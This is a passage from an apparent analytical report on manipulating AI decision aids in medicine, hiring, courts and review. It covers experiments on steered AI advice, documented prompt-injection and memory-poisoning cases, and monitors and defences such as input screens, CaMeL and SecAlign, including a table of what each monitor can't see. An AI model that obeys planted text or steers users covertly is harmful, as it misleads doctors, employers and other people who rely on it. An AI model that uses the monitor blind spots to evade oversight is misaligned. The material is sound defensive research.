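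All of these decisions were hypothetical, so participants had no real money or friendships at stake. Unlike an attacker who plants text in one document, the advisors also had each participant's personality profile and at least ten turns of conversation.

### False explanations and planted errors

The explanation next to a single wrong answer can be enough to keep people's trust, so an attacker may not need a long conversation. In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) studied what they call adversarial explanation attacks. The attacker changes only how the explanation presents the wrong answer, leaving the question, the model and the answer itself alone. The study varied the explanations' type of reasoning, type of evidence, tone and visual format.

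More than 200 people took part, and they trusted wrong answers with manipulated explanations almost as much as right answers with ordinary ones. This alone doesn't prove that the explanations were responsible, since people who can't judge an answer might trust right and wrong ones equally whatever the explanation. Better evidence is that trust in wrong answers varied with the kind of explanation. It was highest when the explanation resembled an expert's, with citations or statistics, a neutral tone and reasoning that suited the subject, and it fell sharply when the style didn't fit.

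The most susceptible participants were younger, had less formal education or already trusted AI a great deal. Highly educated and older people were more sceptical and relied more on their own knowledge. This is compatible with the finding that clinical experience gave physicians no clear protection, because every physician in Barrit and colleagues' experiment was a specialist. The experiment compared more and less experienced specialists, so it doesn't show that a layperson would have done as well.

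A trial summarised in NEJM Clinician measured doctors' performance rather than their trust in explanations. It tested whether training protects them against automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice without enough checking. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. They worked through six invented cases and could choose to consult GPT-4o. One group received error-free suggestions, while the other received suggestions with deliberate, clinically significant errors.

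The group whose advice from the model contained errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning, so 20 hours of training did not fully protect doctors from bad advice. Every participant had taken the course, so the trial can't show how much the training helped, if at all. Only about 70% of participants consulted the model. The others never saw the errors, so the average difference between the groups understates the effect on a doctor who reads the advice.

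The trial tested something milder than steering, because its planted errors were not aimed at one outcome. It is still relevant to steering, because a doctor who can't find a planted mistake has no better chance of finding one that an attacker chose for a reason.

### Doctored medical notes

People also have trouble spotting doctored documents, which an attacker could plant where the aid will read them. In *The Mirage of LLM Guardrails*, Yadav and Yadav (2026) asked 116 people to imagine they were teaching assistants checking students' medical excuse notes, and warned them that students might have altered some notes with AI. Each person judged three notes that an AI model had edited and three that it hadn't.

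The participants flagged 125 of the 348 edited notes, a detection rate of 35.9%. They also flagged about 152 of the 348 unedited ones, a false-positive rate of 43.7%, so they were slightly less likely to flag a note if AI had edited it. Six participants got five of their six notes right, fewer than the roughly eleven expected from guessing. Asking participants to ignore cropping and framing barely changed the detection rate, which was 35.6%.

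The test material probably explains why the detection rate is below the false-positive rate. The unedited notes were templates from an image search, and some had placeholder names such as John Doe, so substituting an ordinary name may well have made a note look more genuine. The researchers also used only the edits that had worked perfectly and changed nothing else, so participants saw only the most convincing forgeries. The participants were online workers paid a dollar each, who had less at stake than a hospital's records staff.

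But a careful expert might not have done much better. The edits changed details such as a patient's name, a date or a diagnosis, and nothing on the page shows whether they are true, so someone would have to phone the clinic to check. The forgeries are also easy to make. When Yadav and Yadav sent 2,100 editing requests to each of three commercial models, Gemini 2.5 refused none, GPT-image-1.5 refused 3.3% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 66%.

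### Why people follow steered advice

In their position paper on human factors, Fan and colleagues argue that users check a model less carefully after it gets the first few tasks right, so a serious error can then pass unnoticed. But users also become reluctant to use the model after a few conspicuous errors, which limits the attacker because the aid can't influence people who don't consult it. For this reason, more frequent attacks were not always more effective in the paper's simulations.

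This account is based on a review of earlier research and on simulated users. The human experiment in *When AI Persuades* supports it only in part. Trust in each answer depended mainly on the explanation that came with it, and little carried over from one task to the next. But trust fell when people repeatedly detected misleading explanations, and it recovered after a run of good ones. People can learn this way only if they detect the problem, and most of the physicians who made harmful decisions reported nothing unusual.

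Relying on an aid that is usually right can also be sensible. Suppose a doctor working alone decides correctly 60% of the time (an invented figure), and take the other rates from Barrit and colleagues: 83% with an aligned model and 25% with an adversarial one. If a share b of the advice is adversarial, a doctor who relies on the aid decides correctly in

83(1 − b) + 25b = 83 − 58b

per cent of cases. This equals 60 when b = 23/58, or about 40%. Below that level, the doctor does better by relying on the aid than by ignoring it. The calculation flatters the aid, because a real one would be less accurate than the aligned model, and it treats a fatal mistake like any other. But it shows why everyday experience won't teach doctors to distrust an aid that someone manipulates once in a thousand cases.

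Fluent writing also makes errors harder to notice. A person who can write a clear paragraph about a drug, with references, has usually read something about it, so readers have learned to treat good writing as a sign of knowledge, but a model writes equally well when it is wrong. MedINT's *Clinical Evidence is Growing Rapidly, and AI May Make It Even Harder* (2026) describes a PLOS Digital Health study in which physicians assessed AI answers to real and complex clinical questions. Their satisfaction with an answer did not correlate with its factual accuracy or clinical appropriateness, and some citations were fabricated or irrelevant. MedINT sells source-verification tools and helped run the study, so it has an interest in this conclusion, although the paper passed peer review.

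Often the person also has nothing to compare the advice with. People consult an aid because they are uncertain or lack the time to read everything, and the aid supplies both the recommendation and the reasons for it. *When AI Persuades* found that people were most vulnerable on medium and hard tasks, and in fact-based fields such as medicine and business. They were less vulnerable in mathematics and law, where more depends on logic. A reader can find the faulty step in a proof by checking each line, but needs outside information to tell that a claim about how often a drug causes bleeding is false.

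In a real hospital, fear of legal blame could increase deference further. If a doctor overrules the aid and is wrong, there may be a record that she rejected correct advice. If she follows wrong advice, she can at least point out that the software recommended it. This fear can't explain the results above, since nobody can sue a participant over an invented case.

### Deciding first and checking sources

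Defenders of human oversight can reply that these experiments tested people in poor conditions. A doctor might resist manipulated advice much better if she reaches a judgement before seeing it, or if she can check it against another source. This is plausible, but the evidence is limited and mostly indirect.

The most useful numbers come from an experiment by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*, a news report in Russian, describes how 50 professional analysts used Claude Code, a programming assistant, to evaluate an advisory programme at a fictional farming cooperative. Each of the four choices they had to make about method, such as how to measure productivity and which farms to include, had two defensible options. A coin flip determined which option the assistant would argue for. The assistant had instructions not to misrepresent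 the data and to change its position if the evidence favoured the other option.

On average, the analysts chose the assistant's option 86% of the time. Because a coin determined that option, they would have matched it about half the time with no influence at all. The assistant therefore changed roughly 72% of the choices that would otherwise have gone the other way:

(86 − 50)/(100 − 50) = 0.72.

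Analysts who had an opinion before talking to the assistant switched in 60% of cases when it disagreed with them and 6% when it agreed. Since 60% is below 72%, a prior opinion seems to help a little, but the figures aren't quite comparable. Nobody assigned the analysts to form an opinion first, so those who had one may have known more about statistics. Even if deciding first explains the whole difference, these analysts still switched in most cases where the assistant disagreed.

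The experiment by Sabour and colleagues is also discouraging. All participants rated the options before they met the advisor, which is a form of committing first, and manipulative advisors still moved many of them to harmful options. No group skipped the first rating, so it might have helped somewhat. A private rating of a fitness tracker is also a much weaker commitment than a doctor's signed diagnosis in a patient's record.

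The assistant seemed to sway the analysts less on the final question of whether to extend the programme to every farm. 54% favoured extending it when the assistant recommended doing so, compared with 36% when it recommended against. The researchers attribute this to the analysts being able, by then, to compare their own results with a fixed threshold, a 3% to 4% improvement in productivity. This would support checking advice against an independent standard. With only 50 people, though, the 18-point gap is too uncertain to show that the assistant had much less influence than on earlier questions, or that it had any influence at all. The standard was also not fully independent, because the assistant had already influenced the methods that produced the results.

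People don't always remember where their opinion came from, which makes it harder to check. In the Anthropic experiment, 77% of the analysts used the assistant's arguments in at least one written justification, sometimes word for word, but only 15% openly acknowledged it. Although 52% considered the final recommendation more their own than the assistant's, the assistant had influenced them about as much as it influenced the others. A colleague reviewing their reports would see what looked like an independent expert opinion. The researchers caution that they made the assistant's positions stronger than usual to measure the effect, so its influence in everyday work may be weaker.

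Warning people about the risk would be easier than changing how they work, but it failed in a large study of autocomplete, software that suggests the next words as someone types. The study, published in Science Advances, found that biased suggestions could shift people's attitudes on social issues (Dolan, 2026, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*). The experiments included more than 2,500 people and covered subjects such as the death penalty and fracking (Neuroscience News, *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*). Participants did not notice the influence, and neither warning them about the bias beforehand nor explaining it afterwards prevented the shift.

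A general warning gives people nothing specific to check, and opinions about fracking have no correct answer. A monitor could instead warn people about a particular recommendation, which might work better. The teaching assistants in the medical-note test also had a general warning, and it may have made them flag more notes of both kinds without helping them tell the two kinds apart.

Checking a source would expose some attacks. A search would show that a product or citation doesn't exist, and a call to the clinic would confirm whether it wrote a note. Checking works less well against omissions. To find a trial the aid left out, a doctor would have to do her own search, which would use up much of the time the aid was supposed to save.

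Relying less on the aid can also make decisions worse when nobody is attacking it. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), a synopsis of an article in the medical journal JAMA, warns that physician supervision may sometimes reduce accuracy, because clinicians can be poor judges of when to trust a model. A hospital that trains its doctors to hold on to their first opinion would lose some of the benefit of good advice. It would therefore make sense to require an independent judgement only where a mistake would cause serious, lasting harm, though in emergency triage there may be no time to write one down.

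## How often does this happen outside the laboratory?

Nobody knows how often attackers succeed in steering decision aids in everyday use. Many attempts have been documented, most of them crude and commercial. There is very little evidence that they changed real advice, and none of the attacks described here is known to have caused a harmful decision.

### Notes planted in assistants' memory

Microsoft (2026) reported in February that companies were using "Summarize with AI" buttons to plant notes in the memory of assistants such as Copilot and ChatGPT. Clicking one opens the reader's assistant with a prompt already typed in. The prompt contains a request to summarize the page and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source.

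Microsoft's security researchers examined links to AI assistants in e-mail traffic over 60 days and found about 50 different requests of this kind from 31 companies in 14 industries, including health, finance and law. All 31 were real businesses, and one sold security products. The most aggressive requests put a complete sales pitch into the assistant's memory. Free software and website plugins generate the buttons, so this takes little skill. Bruce Schneier, a security writer, compares the practice to search-engine optimisation and expects it to become "big business" (Schneier (2026), in *Manipulating AI Summarization Features*).

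These were all attempts, and Microsoft did not report how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the note or whether any answer changed. Its story of a finance director who commits millions to the wrong supplier is hypothetical. Microsoft also says that success varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier. The count of 50 covers only links in e-mail, not buttons on websites.

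*Hidden in Memory* (2026) describes an attack that, in tests, planted a memory in 24 of 25 tries on both ChatGPT and Claude, through the products' ordinary interfaces. But researchers wrote that attack to succeed, while many of the companies probably used whatever text a plugin gave them, so that rate is a poor estimate of how many of the companies' notes were saved.

### Hidden text for AI reviewers

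In July 2025 Nikkei Asia reported that researchers were hiding instructions in preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. The instructions, in white or microscopic type, told any AI reviewer to be favourable. Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, found 18 such papers by searching for typical phrases. In ten, the instructions asked for a positive review, in three for a recommendation to accept, and in two for both. The other three contained an outline of the whole review, with impressive strengths and trivial weaknesses. Many of the instructions were nearly identical, which suggests that authors copied them from each other.

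One author defended the practice as a trap for reviewers who break the rules by using AI. Lin doesn't accept this, because a trap would work just as well without praise for the paper.

The hidden texts don't seem to have been very effective. *Publish to Perish* (2025) tested some of them on a language model. The model still included criticism when told to leave it out. Asking for a positive review made no demonstrable difference, because the model rated the paper very highly without the request. In Lin's own test, hidden text did not change the answer when the user explicitly asked for criticism. Text that researchers designed themselves worked much better, raising review scores from 5.34 to 7.99 in an experiment Lin cites.

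The best evidence that hidden text affects real users comes from conference organisers who planted it. ICML, a large machine-learning conference, requires nearly every paper to have an author who reviews other papers. Before the 2026 conference, the organisers hid instructions in the papers they sent to reviewers, so that a reviewer's language model would include telltale phrases in its review (Library Learning Space). Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) report in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* that the conference rejected 497 papers, about 2% of submissions, because 398 reviewers had broken its rules on AI use.

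The planted text therefore reached real models and changed what they wrote, and the reviewers submitted the result. This still falls short of steering a decision. A model may insert a harmless phrase more readily than it changes its verdict, and a reviewer has less reason to notice the phrase than a changed verdict. The 398 also can't be turned into a success rate, because nobody knows how many other reviewers used a model that ignored the instruction, or how many deleted the phrase before submitting.

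### Hidden keywords in résumés

The largest study of real attempts in a single field concerns job applications. Zhang and colleagues searched 196,682 résumés from hireEZ, a recruiting-software company, for text that a person could not see. Their detector flagged 2,030, or 1.03%. More than nine in ten of these hid only lists of skills, made-up experience or sentences copied from the job advertisement, so that software would match the applicant to the job. About 140 résumés, or 1 in 1,400 of all those searched, contained an explicit instruction to an AI system.

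Applicants were hiding text in résumés before employers used language models, probably to fool keyword searches. In the part of the data that goes back to 2019, the share of résumés with hidden text stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% until 2023. It rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. The paper's abstract says that the practice has become noticeably more common over the past one to two years, which fits the 2024 peak but not the later fall. The number of such résumés kept growing in hireEZ's candidate-matching product, because the total number of résumés grew faster than the share fell.

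Zhang and colleagues call their 1% a conservative lower bound, but the true share could be lower or higher. Their manual checks suggest that about 86% of the flagged résumés contained a deliberate attempt, which would reduce the share to 0.9%. They also checked 100 of the 61,151 résumés that two detectors had passed and found no attempts. A sample that small is compatible with attempts in up to about 3% of the passed résumés, or some 1,800. The main detector had flagged only 793 in the same set.

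The study has no data on who got an interview. Zhang and colleagues also chose not to test the attacks on live screening systems, to avoid harming applicants.

### Court filings

On 24 July 2026 Matthew Elliott, who was suing the New York Bariatric Group without a lawyer, filed a motion in a Connecticut court. It contained tiny white text telling any AI model that reviewed the document to agree with him. According to Mondaq's *The Court Prompt Injection Was The Harmless One*, Judge Walter Spader noticed the text on a printout and ordered Elliott to explain himself.

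Berman (2026), in *Court Sanction for Plaintiff's Use of Prompt-Injection*, quotes the judge's decision of 6 August. Elliott hid text again after an explicit warning, and once more on the morning of the hearing. He said that he had been auditing the court's AI systems and that the later messages were a joke, but the judge did not believe him.

The court does not use AI to review filings, so the hidden text had no effect. The judge had denied the motion after reading it on paper (Mondaq's *Connecticut Court Sanctions Litigant For Hidden “Prompt-Injection” Text In Filings*). He punished the attempt anyway, comparing it to communicating with the judge in a way the other side can't see or answer. Elliott must now file on paper instead of electronically, but he can continue his case.

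A Brazilian labour court had dealt with a similar attempt in May 2026, and this court did use AI. Mondaq reports that two lawyers hid an instruction in their filing to accept their documents without challenge. The court's AI system, Galileu, flagged and blocked the text before the model processed the filing. The court fined the lawyers 10% of the amount in dispute, about $16,000. The case shows that a monitor can catch a real attack, but we can't estimate a detection rate from one case, especially since an attack that Galileu missed would probably not have been reported.

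### Searches of the public web

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) reports 15,300 confirmed prompt injections in a search of 1.2 billion web addresses, or about 1 per 78,000 addresses. A few standard templates accounted for 95% of them. Some of the injections were defensive, since website owners also use hidden text to confuse AI agents or keep them out.

Google searched a similar archive and mostly found pranks, guidance for AI summaries, self-promotion and attempts to keep AI systems away. A few pages tried to steal data or delete a user's files, but their methods were simple. Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google doesn't say how many there were, so the increase may be only a few pages. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that neither Google nor Forcepoint, a security company, found sophisticated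 coordinated campaigns, though Forcepoint's researchers thought that shared templates on different websites pointed to organised tools.

Google looked for well-known phrases, and most of the first matches were articles about prompt injection. The archive also lacks most social media. More seriously, a search for commands can't find a page that simply makes a false claim about a drug.

| Case | What someone observed | Evidence of an effect |
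|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | About 50 memory requests from 31 companies | Not measured |
| Lin | 18 preprints with hidden instructions | Little or none when researchers tested some of the texts |
| Agarwal and colleagues | 398 reviewers who broke AI rules, exposed by the organisers' own hidden text | Changed wording in real reviews |
| Zhang and colleagues | 2,030 résumés flagged for hidden text | Not measured |
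| Berman | Several filings by one litigant | None, because no AI reviewed them |
| Mondaq | One filing by two Brazilian lawyers | None, because software blocked the text |
| *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* | 15,300 injections on web pages | Not measured |

These cases come from marketing, hiring, academic publishing, the courts and the open web, so they can't show how often manipulation happens in hospitals, banks or armed forces. Microsoft's list includes health and finance companies, but those companies were trying to influence their readers' AI assistants. An aid inside a hospital reads different documents and has different attackers.

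### Why nobody knows the true frequency

Successful steering looks like ordinary advice. In the experiment on 225 physicians, only two suspected that the AI model was systematically steering them. Every attack in the table was discovered because a person or a program found the planted text, not because somebody questioned the advice. An attacker who plants no suspicious text, such as a vendor who edits the standing instructions, would be much less likely to appear in a table like this.

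This can make attacks look much less effective than they are. Suppose, using invented figures, that attackers make 1,000 attempts and half succeed. People notice half of the failures, because the text is crude, but only 1% of the successes. The public record would then contain 250 failures and 5 successes. Someone who relied on it would conclude that attacks work about 2% of the time, when the true figure is 50%.

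An operator that discovers steering has reasons to keep quiet. A hospital might worry about lawsuits, and a bank might not want other fraudsters to learn what worked. Even a strict duty to report would cover only the attacks that operators notice.

Academic publishing has a similar gap. Lin points out that authors can add hidden text to the version they submit for review and remove it before publication. Conference submissions are often confidential, so the 18 preprints may come only from authors who forgot to delete the text.

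Incident databases depend heavily on what the press covers. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs one with AI-generated summaries. Its entry on the Connecticut case, *Plaintiff Sanctioned for Attempted AI Prompt Injection in Connecticut Court* (OECD, 2026), is dated 13 August, a week after the decision but the same day as a news report, *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing Telling AI to Side With Them* (Koebler, 2026). The database also contains errors. *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (OECD, 2026) attributes the attacks to more than 50 companies, probably because of a confusion between the number of requests and the number of companies.

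A campaign by 31 companies counts as one entry, and so does a single litigant whose text no AI read. The number of entries is therefore a poor measure of how much steering occurs, and a rise may only reflect greater interest among journalists.

The share of documents that contain an attempt can also understate the share of decisions at risk, because one decision may involve many documents. If 1% of résumés contain hidden text and 200 people apply for a job, the chance that at least one application contains some is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. For explicit instructions, at a rate of 0.07% of résumés, the chance is about 13%. Both figures assume that applicants act independently. The hidden text changes none of these decisions, however, if the employer's software ignores it.

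### Is the threat overstated, or do the successes go unseen?

Some attacks on medical models succeeded more than 90% of the time in tests. These rates may greatly overstate the threat, because the test attackers often controlled the user's message and had time to find text that worked. Real attackers mostly copy simple text and hope it works. Zhang and colleagues found no résumés with text that an algorithm had optimised to fool a model, although researchers have published several methods for producing such text. Google likewise saw no significant use of the advanced attacks that researchers published in 2025. Developers also fix known weaknesses, which may be why Microsoft could not reproduce some of the earlier behaviour.

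However, crude attacks sometimes work. Hiding a list of skills takes no technical knowledge, but it gives the model false information instead of an instruction, and models often accept false information in tests. A button costs the companies in Microsoft's report almost nothing, so they may profit even if only one reader in a thousand ends up with a planted note.

Alternatively, successful attacks may be common but go unseen. The ICML reviews show that planted text can pass through both a model and a person in ordinary use. Some commercial products have had serious weaknesses too. Mondaq reports that in December 2025, researchers at the security company PromptArmor used a planted document to make vLex's legal research assistant show a fake login page. More than 200,000 law firms, bar associations and governments use the vLex platform. The company fixed the flaw.

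The weakness of this view is that it can explain any lack of evidence. If attacks were both common and effective, some should come to light, for instance through a lawsuit, a former employee or a marketing firm that boasts about its results. The longer this doesn't happen, the less likely very widespread steering becomes. The lack of such cases is much weaker evidence against rare attacks on valuable targets, where the attacker has more to gain from staying quiet.

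The evidence suggests that the threat from hidden commands is overstated. The texts that researchers took from real preprints hardly worked, and the attempts in the two court cases failed completely. There is too little evidence to say whether the threat from false information and planted memories is also overstated, because nobody has published a measurement of their effect in real use.

### Evidence that would settle it

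The most direct test would be to repeat real cases without the planted text. An employer could run a copy of its screening system on each flagged résumé twice, once as submitted and once without the hidden text. The difference between the two scores would be the effect of the text. Comparing the interview rates of applicants who do and don't hide text would be less reliable, because the two groups may differ in other ways.

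A company that runs an assistant could do the same with memory. It could count the accounts that contain a planted note, then ask the assistant the same questions with and without the note. Microsoft has published search queries that let some of its business customers see which employees clicked the links. Counting those clicks would at least show how many people the attempts reached.

Hospitals and banks could audit a random sample of AI advice, whether or not anyone had complained about it, and check the documents, memory and standing instructions behind each piece. If the auditors examine n cases and find no manipulation, the true rate is probably below 3/n (with 95% confidence). So 3,000 clean cases would suggest a rate below 1 in 1,000, if the auditors recognise every manipulated case. If they recognise only half, the limit doubles to 1 in 500.

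Operators could also copy the ICML organisers and put harmless markers in a sample of documents. This would show how often planted text gets past both the aid and the staff, though not how often attackers try.

The attempts seen so far would be mostly a nuisance if the repeated cases showed almost no change in scores or answers. If random audits found unreported steering, the public record would be missing the most important attacks.

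## How do monitors of inputs and outputs work?

A monitor checks the data it can read against a standard, such as a list of suspicious phrases or a table of dangerous drug combinations, and raises an alarm when the data fail the check. Which attacks it can catch depends largely on the stage at which it checks a case passing through the decision aid.

Take an invented case. A clinic receives a referral letter, as a PDF, for a patient with an irregular heartbeat. A doctor asks a language model which blood thinner to prescribe. The case then goes through five stages:

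1. Software extracts the text of the letter.
2. The software retrieves guideline passages and joins everything to the standing instructions.
3. The model writes its advice.
4. The doctor reads the advice and prescribes a drug.
5. The hospital stores the advice and the prescription with those of its other patients.

The table follows the same order. The first three monitors work before the model answers, the next three check the answer, and the last three need many cases.

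| Monitor | What it reads | What it compares this with | What happens on an alarm | What it can't see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input screen | The letter and retrieved passages | Known signs of injected commands | The software blocks the text or sends it to a person | False statements, tampered models, altered standing instructions |
| Hidden-text check | The extracted text | The page as a person sees it | The software drops the hidden text | Anything visible, and attacks that don't use a document |
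| Provenance check | The origin and history of a document or model | A list of trusted sources, or a stored fingerprint | Staff exclude or investigate the item | False material from a trusted source |
| Fixed rules | The drug, the dose and the patient's record | A table of dangerous combinations | The software warns the doctor or blocks the order | A slanted choice between safe options |
| Supervisor model | The answer, and usually the case | Its own assessment | It replaces or flags the answer | Whatever also fools the supervisor |
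| Reference check | The claims in the answer | An independent database | The software flags the claim | True but one-sided advice |
| Statistics across cases | Many recommendations | Earlier months or other hospitals | Staff investigate | Rare steering, or steering older than the records |
| Planted test cases | The aid's answers to invented patients | Answers that experts agreed on beforehand | Staff investigate | Attacks that the test cases don't set off |
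| Rating-profile check | The history of each account | The behaviour of ordinary users | The site discounts the ratings | Small numbers of convincing accounts |

Other monitors read the model's reasoning or its internal activations at stage 3, which requires a different kind of access.

### Input screens

An input screen searches text for signs of an attack and gives it a risk score. *ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026) describes one for job applications, which looks for concealed text, unusual characters and sentences that address the evaluator instead of describing the candidate. The most serious sign counts most towards the score and each further sign adds less, so a few weak signs are unlikely to get an honest applicant flagged. The program labels a résumé suspicious at a score of 0.30 or higher and malicious at 0.70 or higher.

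In a test on 104 artificial résumés, the screen flagged 68 of the 72 that contained an attack (94.4%) and none of the 32 clean ones, though with so few clean files the true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 9%. The screen caught all 64 résumés with concealed attack text but missed four of the eight with visible text. Barach argues that this leaves the candidate with a dilemma, because a visible command to the software incriminates its author as soon as a recruiter opens the file. That argument is good for a shortlist of ten but weaker for an employer with thousands of applications, most of which nobody will open.

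Barach also found that all 72 attacks changed the result when there was no defence. When the software removed hidden text, cleaned up the characters and deleted suspicious sentences, 12 of the 72 (16.7%) still did. But the evaluator was a simple program that Barach had written to obey commands, not a language model, and he wrote both the attacks and the screen. The figures show that the parts work as designed, though they don't predict the results an employer would get.

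According to *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), an attacker can also divide an attack among several inputs that the model later combines. A screen that examines each document alone can miss this. To detect it, a monitor may have to link information across sources and keep a record of earlier exchanges. In the blood-thinner case, it would have to examine the letter, the retrieved passages and the assistant's memory together.

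More seriously, a false statement, such as a wrong dose in a planted guideline passage, contains no command for the input screen to find. False information often worked better than commands in tests, so the screen is best at catching the weaker attacks.

### Hidden text

A monitor can check whether a person would see the text, rather than judging its content. Software renders the page as an image, reads the words back from the image and compares them with the text extracted from the file. Any text that appears only in the extracted version is hidden. *CrackedPDFs* (2026), a benchmark for this problem, likewise treats hidden prompts as a mismatch between what a reader sees and what the machine receives. *PhantomLint* (2025) argues that a detector must not depend on the method of hiding, because an attacker can choose from many.

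This monitor needs no list of suspicious phrases, so it also catches planted text that isn't a command, such as the hidden lists of skills in the hireEZ résumés. A screen that looks for commands would miss most of those lists.

A check for hidden text will also flag some files from honest senders. A scanned letter often carries an invisible layer of text so that people can search it, and many documents contain descriptions of pictures for blind readers. The clinic can avoid judging anyone's motives by giving the model only the text that a person can see, as Barach recommends. Honest senders lose little by this, provided the software reads the page accurately.

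Faint writing inside an image is harder to classify as visible or hidden, because that depends on the viewer. In the cancer-image experiment, models followed words that a person would hardly notice. If software could read the image better than a doctor can, it would treat those words as visible.

### Provenance

A provenance check examines where something came from rather than what it contains. It might accept guideline passages only from the hospital's library and compare each file's fingerprint with the one stored when a pharmacist approved the file.

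Trusting by source fails if the attacker controls a trusted source. *The Devil is in the Context* gives the example of a system that trusts e-mail from inside the organisation but not from outside. An attacker inside the organisation passes that check. Distrusting a source also causes problems, because untrusted documents may contain information that the task needs. A referral letter always comes from outside, and the clinic can't treat the patient without it. The clinic could still restrict what the letter may influence, for instance by never letting the aid save a memory from it.

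The same kind of check applies to the model itself. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* describes how researchers inserted false biomedical facts into a model by altering 1.1% of its weights, while preserving its performance on other biomedical tasks. They confirmed the result on 1,025 false facts. No input monitor can catch this, because nobody has tampered with the letter, the guideline or the doctor's question. Comparing the model file with the developer's original would reveal the change, unless the developer made it.

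Goh and colleagues propose that a hospital run such checks before it uses a model. Its IT security team would verify where the training data came from, then where the model came from and whether anyone had tested it for backdoors. A clinical committee would oversee tests of the model's medical reasoning. If a model passes the earlier checks but fails a late one, they want the hospital to escalate the matter as well as reject the model, because the failure may indicate a sophisticated attack. They haven't tested how many tampered models this procedure would stop.

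### Designs that separate data from instructions

A developer can also try to make planted commands harmless, whether or not a monitor notices them. The easiest way is to put markers around the untrusted text and tell the model never to obey anything between them. In Barach's test, this alone reduced successful attacks from 100% to zero, but only because he had programmed the simulated evaluator never to obey text between the markers. Barach acknowledges this and expects the markers to work only partly with a real model. In the separation tests by Zverev and colleagues, no model separated instructions from data well, which supports his expectation.

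CaMeL, a design from 2025, does not rely on one model to make the distinction. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, explain how it divides the work:

1. A privileged model sees the user's request and a description of the available tools, but none of the untrusted documents. It writes a short program that fixes which steps to take.
2. A quarantined model reads the documents. It has no tools and can only return values, such as a date or a summary.
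3. Separate software runs the program, keeps track of where each value came from and checks the operator's rules before any tool acts.

Suppose the doctor asks the aid to find the patient's kidney function in the letter and look up the matching dose. The privileged model writes those two steps before anything reads the letter. If the letter contains a command to send the patient's record elsewhere, the command can't add a third step.

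*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL prevents nearly all attacks on AgentDojo, a benchmark of assistant tasks such as e-mail and banking, with comparable task performance. Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted the benchmark so that several agents share each task, and ran 949 attacks on each of five models. The average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent used it separately and zero with an extension that also protects the messages between agents. Without CaMeL, 36.1% of the attacks succeeded against GPT-4.1 and none against GPT-5.5, so the benchmark can't show any benefit for GPT-5.5.

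CaMeL may reduce task completion more than "comparable" suggests. In a different benchmark of professional tasks, also with several agents, it lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points. The loss was smaller, 13.4 points, for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Part of the loss probably occurs because the privileged model must plan everything before it has seen any documents.

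For a decision aid, the more important limit is that CaMeL doesn't stop an injection from altering the value that the quarantined model returns. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that an injection can do this even though it can't give orders to the privileged model. If the letter leads the quarantined model to report healthy kidneys, the program runs as planned and looks up the wrong dose. CaMeL's rules can stop a value from going to the wrong recipient, but they don't stop this dose because the doctor is the right recipient.

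### The cost of ignoring suspicious text

Other defences train the model itself not to obey injected commands. In *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs*, Hermon, Gupta and colleagues (2026) asked whether models trained this way still process the injected text as data or discard it. In one task, the model lists the universities in a document, and the injected sentence asks which state Stanford University is in. A model that answers "California" has obeyed the sentence. A model that adds Stanford to its list has correctly treated the sentence as data, and one that leaves Stanford out has ignored it.

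Across 1,168 such items, none of the 48 combinations of model, defence and reasoning level had low rates of both obeying and ignoring the planted sentences. Llama 3.3 70B without a defence obeyed 52.2% of them and ignored 3.5%. After SecAlign, a training method that rewards the model for not following injected commands, it obeyed only 0.7% but ignored 29.0%. An ordinary attack success rate would reflect the drop in obeyed sentences but not the rise in ignored ones.

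The loss matters in medicine because honest letters are full of instructions. "Stop the tablets five days before surgery" is a command in a document, and the doctor needs to know about it. Whether the defence is worthwhile depends on how many such sentences are hostile. Let h be that share, and suppose that obeying a hostile sentence does R times as much damage as dropping an honest one. The defence prevents 51.5 percentage points of obedience and adds 25.5 points of dropped text, so it pays when

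51.5 × h × R > 25.5 × (1 − h).

If R is 10, at least 4.7% of the instructions in the letters must be hostile for the defence to be worthwhile. If only one in a thousand is hostile, obeying it must do about 500 times as much damage as mishandling an honest one. The calculation assumes that the benchmark's rates carry over to letters and that the undefended model handles honest instructions correctly, which it won't always do. Even so, a clinic with very few attacks could lose more from this defence than it gains. Hermon and colleagues also conclude that the best choice depends on where the operator uses the model. More reasoning seems to sacrifice less fidelity, since the highest setting increased resistance by an average of 12.6 points and reduced fidelity by only 0.9.

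### Fixed rules

The simplest monitor of the model's output is a lookup table. Software extracts the drug and dose from the advice, checks them in the table against the patient's other drugs, allergies and test results, and warns the doctor about a dangerous combination. The table doesn't depend on the model, so the check works the same way whether the attacker used the letter, the training data or the standing instructions.

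Fixed tables can also be much more thorough than a language model. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (Artsi, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) describes a comparison on real patients' medication lists, in which established interaction databases identified 280 clinically relevant interactions and GPT-4 identified 80. For one dangerous heart rhythm disturbance, the databases flagged 85 interactions and GPT-4 flagged 8, or 19 when the researchers asked about it specifically. GPT-4 is now an old model, and it could not have beaten the databases because they were the standard for the comparison. The gap is still a good reason not to replace the table with a model.

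A rule can approve a harmful decision if the record it checks is wrong. If someone copies a false kidney result from the letter into the patient's record, the table will approve a dose that is safe only for healthy kidneys. Rules also need a clear limit to enforce. A lender can prohibit loans above a certain multiple of income, but hardly anyone could write a rule for choosing between two suitable job candidates.

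### A second model as supervisor

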